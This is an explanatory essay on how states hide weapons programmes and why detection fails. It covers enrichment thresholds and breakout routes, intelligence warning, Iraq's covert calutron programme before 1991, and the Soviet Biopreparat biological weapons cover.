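# Covert weapons programmes and the failure to detect them before they succeed

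## What it means to hide a dangerous capability

A state runs a covert weapons programme when it works towards a dangerous weapon and hides or denies that work. Several states have done so, and more than once other governments learned how far the work had gone only when it was nearly finished, finished, or revealed by a test. Secrecy protects the work from rivals who might bomb it and from suppliers who might stop selling. For many states, it also hides a breach of treaties they have signed that forbid the weapon.

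The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bans its members from making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five that had exploded one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). The other members must also accept safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Members must also destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office.

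### The threshold and the material

A capability threshold is the point at which an actor can do something dangerous that it could not do before. For nuclear weapons, that point is a working bomb. The explosion requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (Samore, 2022) explains that making enough of this material is the hardest technical part of building a bomb for most countries.

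Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Fuel for most power reactors needs 4–5% uranium-235, and bomb makers typically use about 90%. A state can separate the two isotopes in gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect them in cascades, of about 170 machines each in Iran, and run hundreds or thousands of machines at once.

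Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 20% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 965 of the uranium-238 atoms. To get from 20% to 90%, it has to remove only about 27 more. (A real plant also loses some uranium-235.) By Samore's figures, about 75% of the total work is done by the time uranium reaches 4.5%, and about 90% by the time it reaches 20%. The more enriched a state's stock of uranium gas is, the less of it the state needs for one bomb.

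| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Gas needed to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium (Samore) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | about 5,000 kg |
| 5% | 133 | about 1,000 kg |
| 20% | 28 | about 200 kg |
| 60% | 5 | about 60 kg |

A state can do most of the work towards a bomb while giving a civilian reason for it. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in 2009 and said the purpose was to fuel a research reactor in Tehran.

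Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how much material matters. The IAEA (2022) defines it in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more). These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that they are not minimum amounts for a bomb either. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. According to documents that Samore cites, Iran's weapon design needed about 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or about 18 kg of uranium-235.

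Some critics would go much further. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The IAEA lacks the money for any such change. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. The significant quantity is best read as a planning number for inspectors, because a state could divert somewhat less than that and still have enough for a bomb.

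Once a state has nuclear material, it can build the weapon quickly. The IAEA estimates that making finished bomb components takes 7–10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from a pure compound such as an oxide, and 3–12 months from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes that the factories already exist, that the state has rehearsed the process (with substitute metals, for instance), and that it has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimates exclude the time to assemble the device. Samore cites a senior Israeli intelligence officer who in 2020 estimated that going from enriched uranium to a weapon would take up to two years, or under one year for a test device. Both estimates can be right because they describe states at different stages of preparation, but an outsider who cannot see into the workshops does not know which one applies.

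### Hidden, as against unnoticed

Some dangers go unnoticed because nobody adds up their sources, even though nobody is hiding them. Fertiliser from a thousand farms, for example, can ruin a lake. The remedy is better measurement, which works because taking samples does not change how the lake behaves.

A state with a covert programme learns where inspectors go and what satellites can photograph, and arranges its work accordingly. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes two that serve only to deceive inspectors: borrowing nuclear material from another facility during an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Because the state designs its programme around the methods used to detect it, a method that worked well last time may work badly once the state knows about it.

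The same reaction can help the observer. Safeguards are meant partly to deter, since a state that expects to get caught may never start. But the IAEA concedes that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify. A year without a finding might mean that deterrence worked, that no state wanted a bomb, or that a state moved its work out of view.

Actors also differ in what they hide. Before 1991, Iraq hid the existence of a weapons programme, which it ran alongside nuclear work that the IAEA was inspecting. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of its biological weapons work by placing much of it inside a civilian industry. In 1998, India hid the timing of its nuclear tests from governments that already knew it could build a bomb. A search of the whole country might have helped in Iraq, but not in India, where other governments needed to know when the tests would happen.

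### Breakout and sneak-out

The usual names for the routes to a bomb come from the debate over Iran. In a breakout, a state rushes to produce weapons-grade material at its declared sites, hoping to finish before anyone can stop it. In a sneak-out, it produces the material at undeclared sites, which it was obliged to report to inspectors. Samore adds "creep out", in which a state gradually enlarges its declared plants under inspection without ever breaking out.

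Breakout has had most of the public attention, perhaps because it can be calculated. Given the number and power of a state's centrifuges and its stock of partly enriched gas, an analyst can estimate how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to stretch that time from one or two months to about a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) had argued that this was the wrong thing to bargain over, because if Iran went for a bomb it would almost certainly build a secret parallel programme. It wanted the United States to give more ground on centrifuge numbers and press harder for transparency. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* records that American intelligence agencies also thought secret facilities were the likelier route. The Crisis Group found that over three decades virtually every country that wanted the bomb, including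 North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania, had taken the secret route, with varying success.

Inspection is probably part of the reason states build secret enrichment plants. Samore expects that the IAEA would quickly notice 90% enriched uranium at a declared plant. The state would then face sanctions or bombing during the months when it had the material but no usable weapon. Closer monitoring of declared sites therefore strengthens the case for building elsewhere. Monitoring is still useful because a secret enrichment plant takes years to build, and somebody may talk during that time.

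Iran repeatedly failed to keep its nuclear sites secret. Around 1999 its leaders approved a plan to build five nuclear weapons by 2004, using uranium from a secret enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. An exiled opposition group exposed another enrichment site, Natanz, in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France revealed the mountain plant in 2009. Samore concluded in 2022 that sneak-out, or building a weapon in secret, would be Iran's safest route if it could keep the secret, but that it would probably keep creeping towards a weapon instead, at a growing risk of escalation. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

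One Iranian enrichment plant now fits none of these terms well. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency had still not inspected the plant and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. The plant is not an undeclared site, but inspectors know little more about it than if Iran had never declared it.

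### Sources, warnings and errors

Governments do not rely on inspectors alone. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, an introduction from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, lists six basic kinds of source, of which four matter most here:

- Imagery means pictures, above all from satellites and aircraft.
- Signals intelligence covers intercepted communications and other electronic emissions.
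- Human sources are people with inside knowledge, such as defectors, spies and whistleblowers. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics* gives the example of an officer who recruits a scientist from another country's nuclear weapons laboratory.
- Open sources are whatever anyone can read, from newspapers to academic papers.

A photograph may show a large new building without showing what it is for. A scientist could explain its purpose, but could also be lying.

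*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) separates the warning a government wants into two kinds. Strategic warning is notice that a threat has changed in level or character, early enough for officials to prepare. Tactical warning is notice of when, where and how an adversary will strike or make a weapons breakthrough. A government can have one without the other. In 1945 the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months and correctly judged that they would attack, possibly at any time after 1 August. But the Japanese army in Manchuria had no immediate warning of the attack on the night of 8–9 August.

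That example comes from Cynthia Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an essay the CIA released in 1994. Grabo's main point is that evidence often gets scarcer as an attack approaches, though most people expect the opposite. Moving armies and supplies takes weeks or months and is almost impossible to conceal entirely. The remaining steps (staff meetings, handing out ammunition, the order to attack) require little visible activity, and there may even be an apparent lull. Grabo was writing about armies, but the pattern also fits nuclear bombs fairly well. Years of enrichment correspond to the troop movements, and a week or two of metalwork corresponds to the final order. An agency that waits for the last and clearest sign may have little chance of seeing it.

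Intelligence agencies can miss a weapons programme that exists or raise a false alarm over one that does not. Iraq became the standard example of both errors. Inspectors missed a programme there before 1991, and in 2003 the United States went to war over one that it did not find. For a given body of evidence, an analyst who guards harder against one error runs more risk of the other. Davis writes that waiting for hard evidence usually means warning too late, while a prediction without it may persuade nobody. Any money and attention that governments spend on a threat that never arrives are also unavailable for real ones.

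False alarms also weaken the next warning. Before Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Hans Oster, a senior German counterintelligence officer, told the Dutch of nearly every date that Hitler set for the attack. Hitler reportedly postponed it 29 times. When Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, the Dutch did not even alert their forces. Most of his earlier warnings had been accurate when he gave them, but the plan had then changed. Such changes are common. Grabo cites a study of 162 planned attacks, of which about 44% started late and 5% early. Commanders have also moved an attack simply because they believed the enemy had learned the date, so a correct warning can cause the change that makes it look false. Anyone who judges sources only by what happened next will therefore underrate a good one.

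The record of past warnings is also lopsided. Davis notes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, so the lessons come mostly from failures. Studies of failures can explain how an agency missed a programme, but they cannot give the detection probability, which is the chance that a given search would find a programme if it existed. Estimating that would also require counting the programmes caught early and those not yet found.

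## Building in secret beside an inspected programme: Iraq, 1981–1991

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, near Baghdad. The reactor had not yet started up. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA inspections, but Israel was convinced that Iraq would use Osirak to make plutonium for bombs. Saddam Hussein had given Israel grounds to think so in 1975 when, as vice-president, he publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

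After the raid, Iraq stayed in the treaty and kept admitting inspectors to Tuwaitha, but began a secret programme to enrich uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, the programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had cost perhaps $5–10 billion, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). Davis and Kay had both served on the inspection teams that uncovered the programme.

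### Did the raid delay a bomb or hide the work?

Defenders of the raid argue that it caused a decisive delay in Iraq's nuclear programme. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that without the raid Saddam might have had a bomb in time for the Gulf War. Reiter set out their case and rejected it in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005).

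Much depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Iraqi scientists estimated about 2 kg a year, the French about 4 kg and the Israelis about 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. A declassified CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), put it at about 1 kg, or possibly 10 kg if Iraq surrounded the core with a blanket of natural uranium. The CIA strongly believed that the IAEA or the French would notice a blanket. Reiter calculates that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

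Critics, including the former IAEA inspector Roger Richter, thought Iraq could have evaded these checks. Iraq had already kept IAEA inspectors out for some months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, saying the site was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Defenders of the raid also argue that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq had not solved the weapon's design by then, so plutonium would not have given it a bomb either. He also points out that the programme grew after the raid from about 400 scientists to 7,000, and that Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979, to work on it and eventually run it.

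Jafar later told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. His account is convenient, since it blames Israel and implies that Iraq had been honest until then. Davis and Kay noticed a "we hadn't cheated yet" tone in such conversations. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment methods before the bombing, though by Iraq's account its leaders decided to pursue them only afterwards.

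Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. She describes Iraq's pursuit of the bomb before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*).

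Lewis (2005) sees the central question as whether a plutonium reactor under safeguards is riskier than a clandestine enrichment programme, and he would rather face the reactor. He seems right, at least about detection. To misuse Osirak, Iraq would have had to deceive foreigners who worked in the building, whereas almost everyone on site in the enrichment programme was Iraqi.

Iraq deliberately stayed in the treaty as part of the concealment. According to Reiter, Jafar persuaded Saddam that leaving would look like proof of Iraq's intentions: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

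### An old method that few people expected

In late 1981 Iraq chose electromagnetic isotope separation as its main way to enrich uranium. The method separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 using their small difference in mass. A separator turns a uranium compound into vapour, gives the uranium atoms an electric charge, and accelerates them through about 35,000 volts into a magnetic field inside a vacuum chamber. The field bends the atoms' paths into circles, and the heavier uranium-238 atoms travel in slightly wider ones.

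The circle's radius grows with the square root of the mass, so the circle for uranium-238 is only about 0.6% wider. In Iraq's largest machines, with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two beams are about 15 mm apart after half a turn and land in separate collector pockets. The beams spread and partly overlap, so one pass does not give pure uranium-235. Iraq designed its large separators to reach 18%, and a smaller second-stage machine to take that product to 93%.

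Operators have to stop each separator to empty it, and the yield is tiny. A large separator working exactly as designed would collect about 14 grams of uranium-235 a month, by Albright's figures. Iraq planned to run 70 of them at one plant.

The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It gave them up once gaseous diffusion, a competing method, was working, and later declassified much of the technology. American analysts discounted calutrons in Iraq because the machines had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges.

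Iraq's 1981 evaluation favoured the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium because the open literature documented it well, export-control lists did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi engineers could make the prototypes themselves. The separators were large but had no fast-moving parts, which suited an inexperienced workforce. If one broke down, the others could keep running. Iraq also had cheap electricity. It later abandoned gaseous diffusion. Its officials told inspectors that this was partly because the necessary purchases would have attracted attention.

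Thorne (1992), who had led one of the inspection teams, objected in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* to calling calutrons "obsolete". Computers and decades of work on particle accelerators, Thorne pointed out, could transform the process for a state that did not mind the expense. Analysts had judged calutrons by how economically they could enrich uranium, but Iraq cared much more about doing it without anyone noticing.

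According to *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001), American studies in the late 1970s, unpublished at the time, had identified calutrons as a possible route to a bomb. Gsponer, a physicist, also writes that he realised in 1979 that Iraq wanted the technology, after Iraqi engineers repeatedly approached a colleague at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. His account is contested. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, called his claims about military uses of the laboratory "pure invention".

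The method made both the purchases and the plants easier to hide. Each large separator needed iron magnet poles 4.5 metres across. Iraq ordered them from European foundries as rough castings, to specifications meant to avoid suspicion, so the foundries would have had little reason to connect them with uranium. Iraq then machined the castings to their final shape at home.

Iraq built the production plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings to Iraqi designs, and Iraq told inspectors in 1991 that the site made electrical transformers. Tarmiya had no air defences and no rings of fences, the usual marks of a secret military plant, because the surrounding area was already a military exclusion zone. Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used, and fitted filters that could keep particles from escaping into the air.

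Iraqi builders used the same plans to begin a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km to the north-west. If an enemy found and destroyed one, the other might survive. No foreign contractor worked on the twin, so fewer people could reveal it.

### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period to check two research reactors, a small fuel-fabrication laboratory and a store. According to Thorne, these declared facilities occupied "not much more than a quarter of the site". From 1987 Iraq ran experimental separators in another building on the site.

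The inspectors were following their rules. Safeguards then covered the nuclear material that a state declared, and Iraq had not declared the material in the other buildings. The IAEA could call for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country. Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied information that would justify it. IAEA policy was also not to work with intelligence agencies. (The agency has since changed both its powers and its use of intelligence.)

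Iraq also cheated at a reactor that inspectors did visit. In 1988 it separated about 2 grams of plutonium from a spent fuel element that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. It then made its own fuel, irradiated it in the Soviet-supplied reactor and separated almost 3 grams more, a clear breach of its safeguards agreement. The plutonium itself brought Iraq no closer to a bomb, since it came to less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, but the work let Iraq's scientists practise separating it. Inspectors learned of this only in 1991.

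Iraq also had an unreported supply of uranium. In July 1991 it admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium in various forms, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some produced by its own phosphate-fertiliser industry. Even perfect accounting of the material at Tuwaitha would not have revealed this supply.

### How the programme came to light

Coalition bombers hit Tarmiya, the most important enrichment plant, partly by luck. Analysts had marked it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Early in the war an American plane, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out. That reaction led the coalition to destroy Tarmiya and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat in large raids, although it still did not know what the buildings were for.

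After the war, on 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its nuclear-weapons material and facilities and to open them to inspection. On 18 April Iraq declared that it had no weapons-usable material, though the IAEA had been checking its highly enriched reactor fuel for years. Nine days later Iraq admitted to some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

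The first inspection team arrived in mid-May. The Iraqis helped it find and measure the reactor fuel, which they had moved out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried in pits on farmland. They were much less helpful about the rest of Tuwaitha. The team found the bombed buildings stripped of equipment, some of them wrecked further, and rubble from elsewhere spread over the traces. At Tarmiya the team noticed an enormous electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense in a transformer factory.

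While the team was still in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and told Western officials that he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Soon after the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime calutron project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The photographs supported the engineer's account, which explained what they showed.

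The next team went looking for the discs, which were separator magnets. On 23 June Iraqi guards refused it entry to a military site at Abu Ghraib, where the inspectors could hear heavy machinery moving inside. When the Iraqis let them in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another base, near Fallujah. Guards blocked the gate again but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks driving out of the back. Others drove about 30 km round the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired on them. When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy and let the inspectors spend two days examining it.

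The photographs made further denial very difficult. On 7 July, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq declared that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It still denied that it had meant to build a weapon.

Documents disproved that in September. The New York Times reported that a recent defector had identified the building and room in Baghdad where Iraq kept its nuclear records. A 45-member team led by Kay searched a design centre at dawn on 23 September and found calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core. The next day, across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months, the team found the staff and purchasing records of the weapons programme, which Iraq had code-named Petrochemical-3.

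Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days. The inspectors had hidden documents and hard disks in their clothes, and they read some of the papers to headquarters over the phone. In October Iraq acknowledged that it had done weapons research, and then that it had built the Al Atheer site to support the weapons work. Inspectors identified Al Atheer as the main site for developing and testing the bomb, and had its production buildings blown up in 1992.

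Reports of a secret underground reactor persisted after the war, and inspectors went on several missions to look for it but found no evidence that it existed. Iraq also denied having a laser enrichment programme until 1994, when other governments told the IAEA about it. Even then, Iraq admitted to the programme, which had made little progress, only after four days of questioning.

### How close Iraq was

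According to the introduction to Davis and Kay's article, Iraq was 18–30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. In the main text, Davis and Kay are more cautious, writing that the Tarmiya plant could have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year at its design output, enough for one or two bombs, but that they did not know whether Iraq could ever have reached that output.

Albright, who also took part in the inspections, later analysed the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized and found that the machines had performed poorly. Only eight of Tarmiya's 70 planned large separators were running when the war began. In their best month, November 1990, they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, roughly 5% of what eight machines should have produced.

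Part of the early overestimate came from a misunderstanding of the word "availability", which Iraq had declared to be 35% for its separators at Tuwaitha. Inspectors took this to mean that the machines ran at full design output 35% of the time, but the Iraqis meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Measured against design output, the figure for 1990 was about 15%.

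Iraq declared a total of about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium from the two sites, nearly all of it low-enriched. It contained roughly 75 grams of uranium-235, or 0.3% of a significant quantity. These are Iraq's own figures, but the seized reports, which its engineers wrote for their superiors before the war, describe the same frequent breakdowns.

| Source of estimate | Route | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
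| American analysts in 1990 (New York Times) | Any | One crude device in under a year with a crash effort; 5–10 years for regular production |
| Davis and Kay, 1992 | Enrichment | Enough material for a bomb in 18–30 months |
| Albright, earliest case | Electromagnetic separation | 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1992 from low-enriched feed, or mid-1993 from natural uranium |
| Albright, likely case | Electromagnetic separation and centrifuges | Enough for a first weapon by 1995 |
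| Several inspectors, cited by Albright | Safeguarded reactor fuel | One device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle |

The estimates of 18–30 months and 1995 differ mostly over engineering. The shorter one fits a plant that worked about as planned, while Albright allowed for years of repairs. His estimate seems better supported because he had the production records. He still thought Iraq would eventually have solved the problems, and projected that it would have had enough material for almost 20 bombs by the end of the century.

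Centrifuges account for much of that projection. Iraq's centrifuge team, which German experts had helped from 1988 to 1990, was making steadier progress, though it too was a few years from a working plant. Analysts had therefore been right to suspect centrifuges, but they were wrong to stop looking for anything else.

### The crash plan

Iraq's quickest route to a bomb used material that the IAEA already knew about. France and the Soviet Union had supplied highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and Iraq held about 39.5 kg of such uranium, enriched to an average of 84%. This was more than one significant quantity, and it needed little or no further enrichment.

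In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to take this fuel and finish a bomb within six months. Inspectors came only twice a year, so Iraq could have removed the fuel just after a visit and had about six months before anyone found it missing.

One team would dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium, at a rate of one fuel element a day, and another would turn the uranium into metal. A third would build a cascade of about 50 centrifuges to raise the Soviet-supplied part to 93%. The centrifuge team fell behind first. The trade embargo cut it off from foreign parts, and only about 20 of its 50 carbon-fibre rotors were good enough to use. Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the programme, said that his colleagues also calculated how to build a bomb without the extra enrichment. (Other participants have disputed much of what Hamza has said about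 his own role.)

The extraction plant was ready to start on 17 January 1991, the day the bombing began. Workers had cut the ends off a single fuel element. The bombing wrecked the plant, and Iraq never extracted any of the uranium. Even if the extraction had worked, the weapons designers would still have had to finish the explosive lenses that would squeeze the core and the device that would start the chain reaction. Their design was about 120 cm across, but Iraq's missile could only carry a warhead of 70–80 cm.

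Inspectors handled and measured this fuel in May 1991 but learned what Iraq had planned for it only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had given the order, defected in 1995. The plan may be another reason Iraq had moved the fuel to farmland during the war. Albright takes the effort to save the fuel as partial evidence that Iraq meant to revive the project.

### What was known before the war

American intelligence had suspected Iraq for more than a decade. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Iraq’s Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979) reported "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on nuclear weapons, but concluded from the scale of its nuclear programme that it was secretly seeking the ability to make them.

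Four years later the CIA was, if anything, less suspicious. In its 1983 assessment, it found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq and did not expect Iraq to produce bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help. That forecast held up well, but the CIA was wrong to think everything depended on whether a foreign supplier would sell Iraq a large reactor. It discussed plutonium at length and thought Iraq's interest in laser enrichment was unlikely to lead anywhere soon. Iraq had begun working on electromagnetic enrichment the year before. The CIA did note that Iraq had paid more attention to keeping its nuclear work covert since the raid. This secrecy made the lack of visible weapons work weaker evidence that there was none.

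By 1990 American analysts believed that Iraq could build one crude device in under a year if it rushed. Inspectors later estimated that the crash plan would have taken 10–16 months from the order, which is close to that. Governments could judge this part of the problem best because they knew about the reactor fuel. They did not know about the electromagnetic programme, the purpose of Tarmiya and its twin, the plutonium experiments or the bomb factory at Al Atheer, and they badly underestimated the number of people involved.

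Davis and Kay blame politics as well as technical prejudice. The United States had leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran, and the IAEA was annoyed with Israel over Osirak, so both may have been less inclined to look hard. The failure also limited what bombing could achieve in 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, the coalition did not know the full extent of the enrichment programme and missed significant parts of it, which inspectors then had to find and destroy on the ground.

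## Hiding weapons work inside a civilian industry: the Soviet biological programme

Iraq had to hide its bomb programme from visiting inspectors, but the Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme more easily because the Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the convention on 10 April 1972. At about the same time, its leaders ordered a large expansion of the programme that the treaty would ban, and the work continued for almost twenty years. Western governments suspected some military sites, but they learned how large the civilian side was only when one of its directors defected in 1989.

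### Why the programme grew after the ban

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Most senior officers relied on nuclear weapons instead. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. According to one participant, the high command considered closing the programme.

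Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme's revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted the state to fund molecular biology, in which the Soviet Union lagged far behind the West, and he promoted it as a source of weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas cannot vouch for the quotation, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov's influence mattered most.

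Suspicion of the United States helped the case for the Soviet programme. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American and foreign journalists watched the stocks being destroyed. In August 1972 Soviet officials toured a former weapons laboratory that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret programme that the Americans were still making biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false. The claim was hard to disprove because a believer could answer that the work had moved into universities and private companies, much as the Soviet Union was then arranging to move its own weapons work into civilian institutions.

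Weapons kept secret could not deter anyone, but the Soviet Union could not admit to having them once it had signed the convention. In June 1975 its representative told the UN disarmament conference that it had never had an offensive programme and so had nothing to destroy. Old newspapers gave reason to question that claim. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov had declared in a speech that if enemies used poison gas or bacteria against the country, it was "fully prepared" to use them too.

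### Military institutes and a civilian front

The Defence Ministry's 15th Main Directorate ran the programme under the cover name Post Office Box A-1968. The directorate had its own institutes and also directed Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes the programme's main parts.

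| Body | Public role | Part in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Military research | Institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk; a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea |
| Biopreparat | Medicines and vaccines | Institutes at Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany and Obolensk; a production base at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Farming | Weapons against livestock and crops |
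| Ministry of Health | Public health, including an "anti-plague system" for controlling dangerous infections | Mostly defence against biological attack, with some help to the weapons side |

Soviet officials gave every secret activity a layered cover story, which they called a legend. People who lived near a Biopreparat institute heard that it did civilian research, and about 15% of its work was civilian. A curious local official would hear that the institute was secret because it worked on defence against biological attack. This was hard to dispute because the Soviet Union did have a large defensive programme, called Problem 5, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows defence. Only people with a special "F" clearance were supposed to know that the aim was weapons. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, about 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

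Most of the programme's scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work, according to Zilinskas. Some may have claimed ignorance afterwards because it was convenient. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone naive could have failed to understand what the work was for.

The secret was also closely held among senior officials. The programme was classified above nuclear weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention was about to make it illegal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about how they had expected to fight a war. Zilinskas found neither "biology" nor "biological" anywhere in the two volumes of results.

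This compartmentalisation still makes it hard to say how big the programme was. Zilinskas estimates that at its peak in the late 1980s it was probably more than ten times the size of the American programme before 1969, and more than a hundred times the size of Iraq's before 1991. Commonly quoted staff totals range from about 30,000 to about 60,000, partly because some people count only Biopreparat and others add the military institutes and the ministries. Nearly everything outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat employees, who saw little of the military side, which Zilinskas believes was larger and more important.

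Estimates of output are even less reliable, because several plants were reserve capacity for wartime. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that Stepnogorsk was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. We can infer little from that about how much the Soviet Union had in store. Former participants and historians also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever developed a working biological warhead for its long-range missiles.

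### Why biology suits this cover

Iraq's plant at Tarmiya stood out for its electricity supply, but a biological weapons plant has few such giveaways. It needs fermenters, cold stores, animal houses and air filters, and so does a vaccine plant. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, food supplements and animal feed, so new buildings full of fermenters needed no explanation.

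It is also hard to tell from outside whether a laboratory is breaking the convention, which bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same culture can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what the staff intend to do with it. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Biology has no equivalent threshold, because a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone can be grown into a large stock.

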